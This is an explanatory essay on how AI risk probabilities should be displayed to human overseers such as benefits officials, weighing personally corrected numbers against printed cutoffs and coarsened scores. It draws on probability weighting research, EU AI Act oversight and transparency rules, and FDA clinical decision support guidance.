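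Hierarchical models, like the one Dreyfuss and Hoong fitted to loan specialists, can reduce the noise in individual estimates. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* found that this approach made parameters more stable over time, but how much it helped depended on the measure used. Predicting new choices is the better test, because these models pull everyone's estimates towards a common average, which tends to bring a person's two estimates closer together even if they are no more accurate.

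All of these retests used gambles both times, so they show that people are fairly consistent about gambles, but a designer needs to know more than that. Grubb and colleagues, and Frydman and Jin, found that the curve changes with the range of sums and probabilities on offer. It also tends to be higher for losses than for gains. An official deciding whether to suspend a payment faces two possible bad outcomes, and nobody has shown which of the official's curves would apply.

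A rougher classification of overseers may be more practical. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) analysed two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one. Roughly 80% of participants distorted probabilities, to varying degrees, while 20% took them almost at face value, and nearly everyone fell clearly into one group or the other. If overseers are similar, a correction for everyone would mislead about one in five of them, but an organization might be able to identify those people without measuring everyone's exact curve.

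### What the curve measures

Dozens of studies have replicated the pattern in people's choices, as the research blog Data Colada notes, but researchers disagree about its cause. Some think the curve reflects a lasting preference about risk. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) instead connects it to people's doubts about which choice is best for them. Participants who were less sure of their answers responded less to differences in probability, both when making choices and when revising beliefs. This kind of doubt could therefore contribute to probability weighting as well as conservatism.

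Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argues that the pattern arises largely because it is hard to work out what a gamble is worth. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. Any other valuation of the riskless set is a mistake, yet participants' valuations showed the pattern about as strongly as they did with the lotteries. People who made larger errors with the riskless sets also tended to show a stronger pattern with the lotteries.

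Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the similarity between the two versions to a confusing design. The similarity came from the roughly 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the riskless sets correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

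Oprea responded that some of the criticisms target claims the original paper did not make, and that the paper argues that complexity influences how people value lotteries. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the anomalies are "in large part" mistakes caused by complexity. In a shorter reply, Oprea added that economists have long been ambivalent about what prospect theory describes.

The reanalysis is a serious problem for the stronger claim, because someone who mistook the riskless set for a lottery would naturally value both alike. But people who answer every comprehension question correctly probably also find the valuations easier, so looking only at them would hide some of the effect of complexity. Their results are also consistent with Enke and Graeber's explanation, since a careful person can calculate that the riskless set is worth $22.50 but can't calculate how much a 90%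 chance of $25 is worth to them.

The choice of display depends on why an official underweights 90%. If the reason is that it is hard to weigh a probability against two kinds of harm, the office can do the weighing once and print "90%, above the office's cutoff of 83%" for everyone, without measuring anyone's curve. If the official has a settled dislike of acting without certainty, the cutoff might not change their decision, and an altered number would override their preference. An office may reasonably override that preference when officials are deciding about other people's money and welfare, but it should know that it is doing so. An experiment could compare the standard 90%, the corrected 97% and the 90% with a cutoff, among people whose curves the researchers had already measured.

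### Two numbers for one case

Suppose one official in the benefits office has a curvature of 0.71 and sees corrected numbers, while a colleague reads probabilities literally and sees the calibrated ones. The office suspends payments when the probability of fraud is above 83%, and each official compares the weight they give the number they see with that cutoff. The office should therefore continue payment on a claim with a calibrated probability of 80% and suspend it on one with 90%.

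| Who reads which number | Claim at 80% | Claim at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First official, own screen | Sees 91%, treats it as 80%, continues | Sees 97%, treats it as 90%, suspends |
| Colleague, own screen | Sees 80%, continues | Sees 90%, suspends |
| Colleague, from the first official's notes | Reads 91%, suspends (wrong) | Reads 97%, suspends |
| First official, from the colleague's notes | Reads 80%, treats it as 68%, continues | Reads 90%, treats it as 79%, continues (wrong) |

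Both officials decide correctly from their own screens, but either can go wrong after a handover. The software could store only the calibrated probability and convert it for whoever opens the file, but it cannot convert the numbers people quote in emails or phone calls.

Officials who discuss the estimate with each other will also notice the difference. If nobody has told them about the correction, they may conclude that the AI gives inconsistent answers and trust it less. They might also treat 90% and 97% as two separate assessments and settle on a number in between, which would be wrong for both of them.

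Showing each official a different display would also complicate appeals. If the first official would have let the payment continue after seeing 90%, then showing 97% helped cause the suspension. To explain the decision honestly, the office would have to tell the claimant this, and that it chose to show 97% because of its estimate of how that official responds to probabilities. Many officials would not want such an estimate discussed at a hearing, and a claimant's lawyer could use it to challenge the official's other decisions.

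Comparing the records with outcomes is easier, provided the office records the calibrated probability, the displayed number and the version of the correction for every decision. Of 1,000 claims displayed at 97% to the first official, about 900 should turn out to be fraudulent, so an auditor who had only the displayed numbers would call the AI overconfident. If the auditor pooled these claims with an equal number displayed at 97% to the colleague, about 93.5% would be fraudulent, and no single recalibration would suit both officials.

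### Telling overseers about the correction

A person who sees "97%" will normally take it to mean that 97 in 100 such cases are positive. Showing them that number without explanation when the AI's estimate is 90% gives them a false belief about the case, even if the aim is to improve their decision.

Telling overseers that the display is adjusted removes the deception if they understand the adjustment, but it may also remove the benefit. An official who learns that 97% on their screen stands for 90% can convert it back, and may then give the 90% a weight of 79%, as before. An official who knows only that the office has raised the number may guess how much to subtract. If they guess that the real estimate is 85%, they will give it a weight of about 73%, which is further from 90% than the 79% they would have given it with the standard display.

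The correction could still work if people react to the number on the screen more than to what they know about it. Some people set their watch a few minutes fast for this reason, though many learn to subtract the minutes. Participants in Li and Steyvers' dot task adjusted to an overconfident AI within 50 trials without any explanation, which makes a lasting effect less likely. Officials might agree in advance to an altered display, which would answer much of the ethical objection as it applies to them, but the claimant would not have agreed to it.

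A printed cutoff avoids this problem because "above 83%" remains true and useful even when the official knows exactly why it is on the screen.

### European and American rules

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

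The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers of high-risk AI to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article does not mention automation neglect, which the radiologists and Danish doctors showed on average. It also does not specify whether a risk should appear as a percentage, a category or a yes-or-no signal, or whether different overseers may see different displays.

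Showing 97% without disclosing the correction would be hard to reconcile with the requirement on correct interpretation, because an official who took the number literally would expect three mistakes in 100 suspensions instead of ten. A supplier could argue that the official ends up acting as if the number were 90%, but would probably still have to explain the correction in the instructions. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the AI's accuracy and, where applicable, help users interpret its output.

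For most uses in Annex III, people seriously affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right does not specifically cover the number an official saw, but the AI's role in the first official's suspension is difficult to explain without that number.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, and these may contain more detailed rules.

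The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its non-binding guidance from January 2026, explains which. Software that analyses medical images is a medical device, so AI that reads chest X-rays or detects blood clots on scans needs to meet the FDA's device requirements. The same applies to software for urgent decisions.

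The FDA has become more lenient about some other risk scores. A program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement if it meets the other conditions, but not if it predicts problems in the next 24 hours. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that the FDA deleted an earlier statement that a risk score for a specific disease would not meet one of its criteria for exemption. The FDA still thinks software with a single output fails this criterion, but it chooses not to enforce the rules against some of this software and could reverse that choice.

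Exempt software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA recommends describing the method, data and validation results in plain language, and pointing out missing patient information. A secret adjustment for each doctor would undermine this, because the doctor could not check how the software reached the number. The guidance allows software to tailor sets of medical orders to a clinician's preferences, but this only changes which options the clinician can choose from. The FDA does not extend that permission to probabilities.

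The guidance covers neither the format of a risk score nor how the overseer weights it. The FDA may address displays in other documents. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalize guidance on AI-enabled devices during the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October.

### Comparing the designs

Showing everyone the same number lets officials discuss a case, hand it over and defend it at an appeal without converting anything. They can learn what 90% means from colleagues' cases as well as their own, and an auditor can check the AI directly. The number also needs no personalizing and cannot go out of date when an official's habits change. However, the official who gives 90% a weight of 79% will keep making the same mistake unless something else on the screen, such as a cutoff, helps.

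An office could instead keep **one number on record and vary the explanation**. The official who doubts the AI would see how often its 90% estimates had been right. The one who underweights the number would see the cutoff, and the one with an unusually high threshold would have to give a reason for letting the payment continue. If the office misjudged an official, that person would see an unnecessary message but still have the right probability, so the mistake would do less damage than an error in a personally altered number.

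But the office would still have to find out why each official decides as they do, and the messages might not work. The Danish doctors counted overlapping evidence twice despite a reminder on every screen. Messages that appeared only when officials disagreed with the AI could also pressure them to agree, even when they had good reasons not to.

**Coarsening for a whole group** has the best experimental support among professionals, which comes from Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment with loan specialists. An office could show everyone the same true signal without measuring anyone's curve. The case for it is strongest where overseers have little information of their own, because an official who has interviewed the claimant may need the exact score to judge whether to overrule the AI. Making the exact score available on request would help such officials and help with appeals, but some officials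 would always request it.

**Personally altered numbers** are the only design here that tries to cancel each person's distortion directly. They could help an official who believes the AI's estimates, has a large and stable distortion, works alone on similar cases and has no information that the AI lacks. This official might ignore a printed cutoff but still respond to a higher number, so the correction could prevent many wrong decisions without training or extra effort. Nobody has tested a display fitted to one person's measured curve against a standard display with the cutoff printed beside it. If the law allowed it, an office that was sure its official had no extra information could also let the AI decide those cases.
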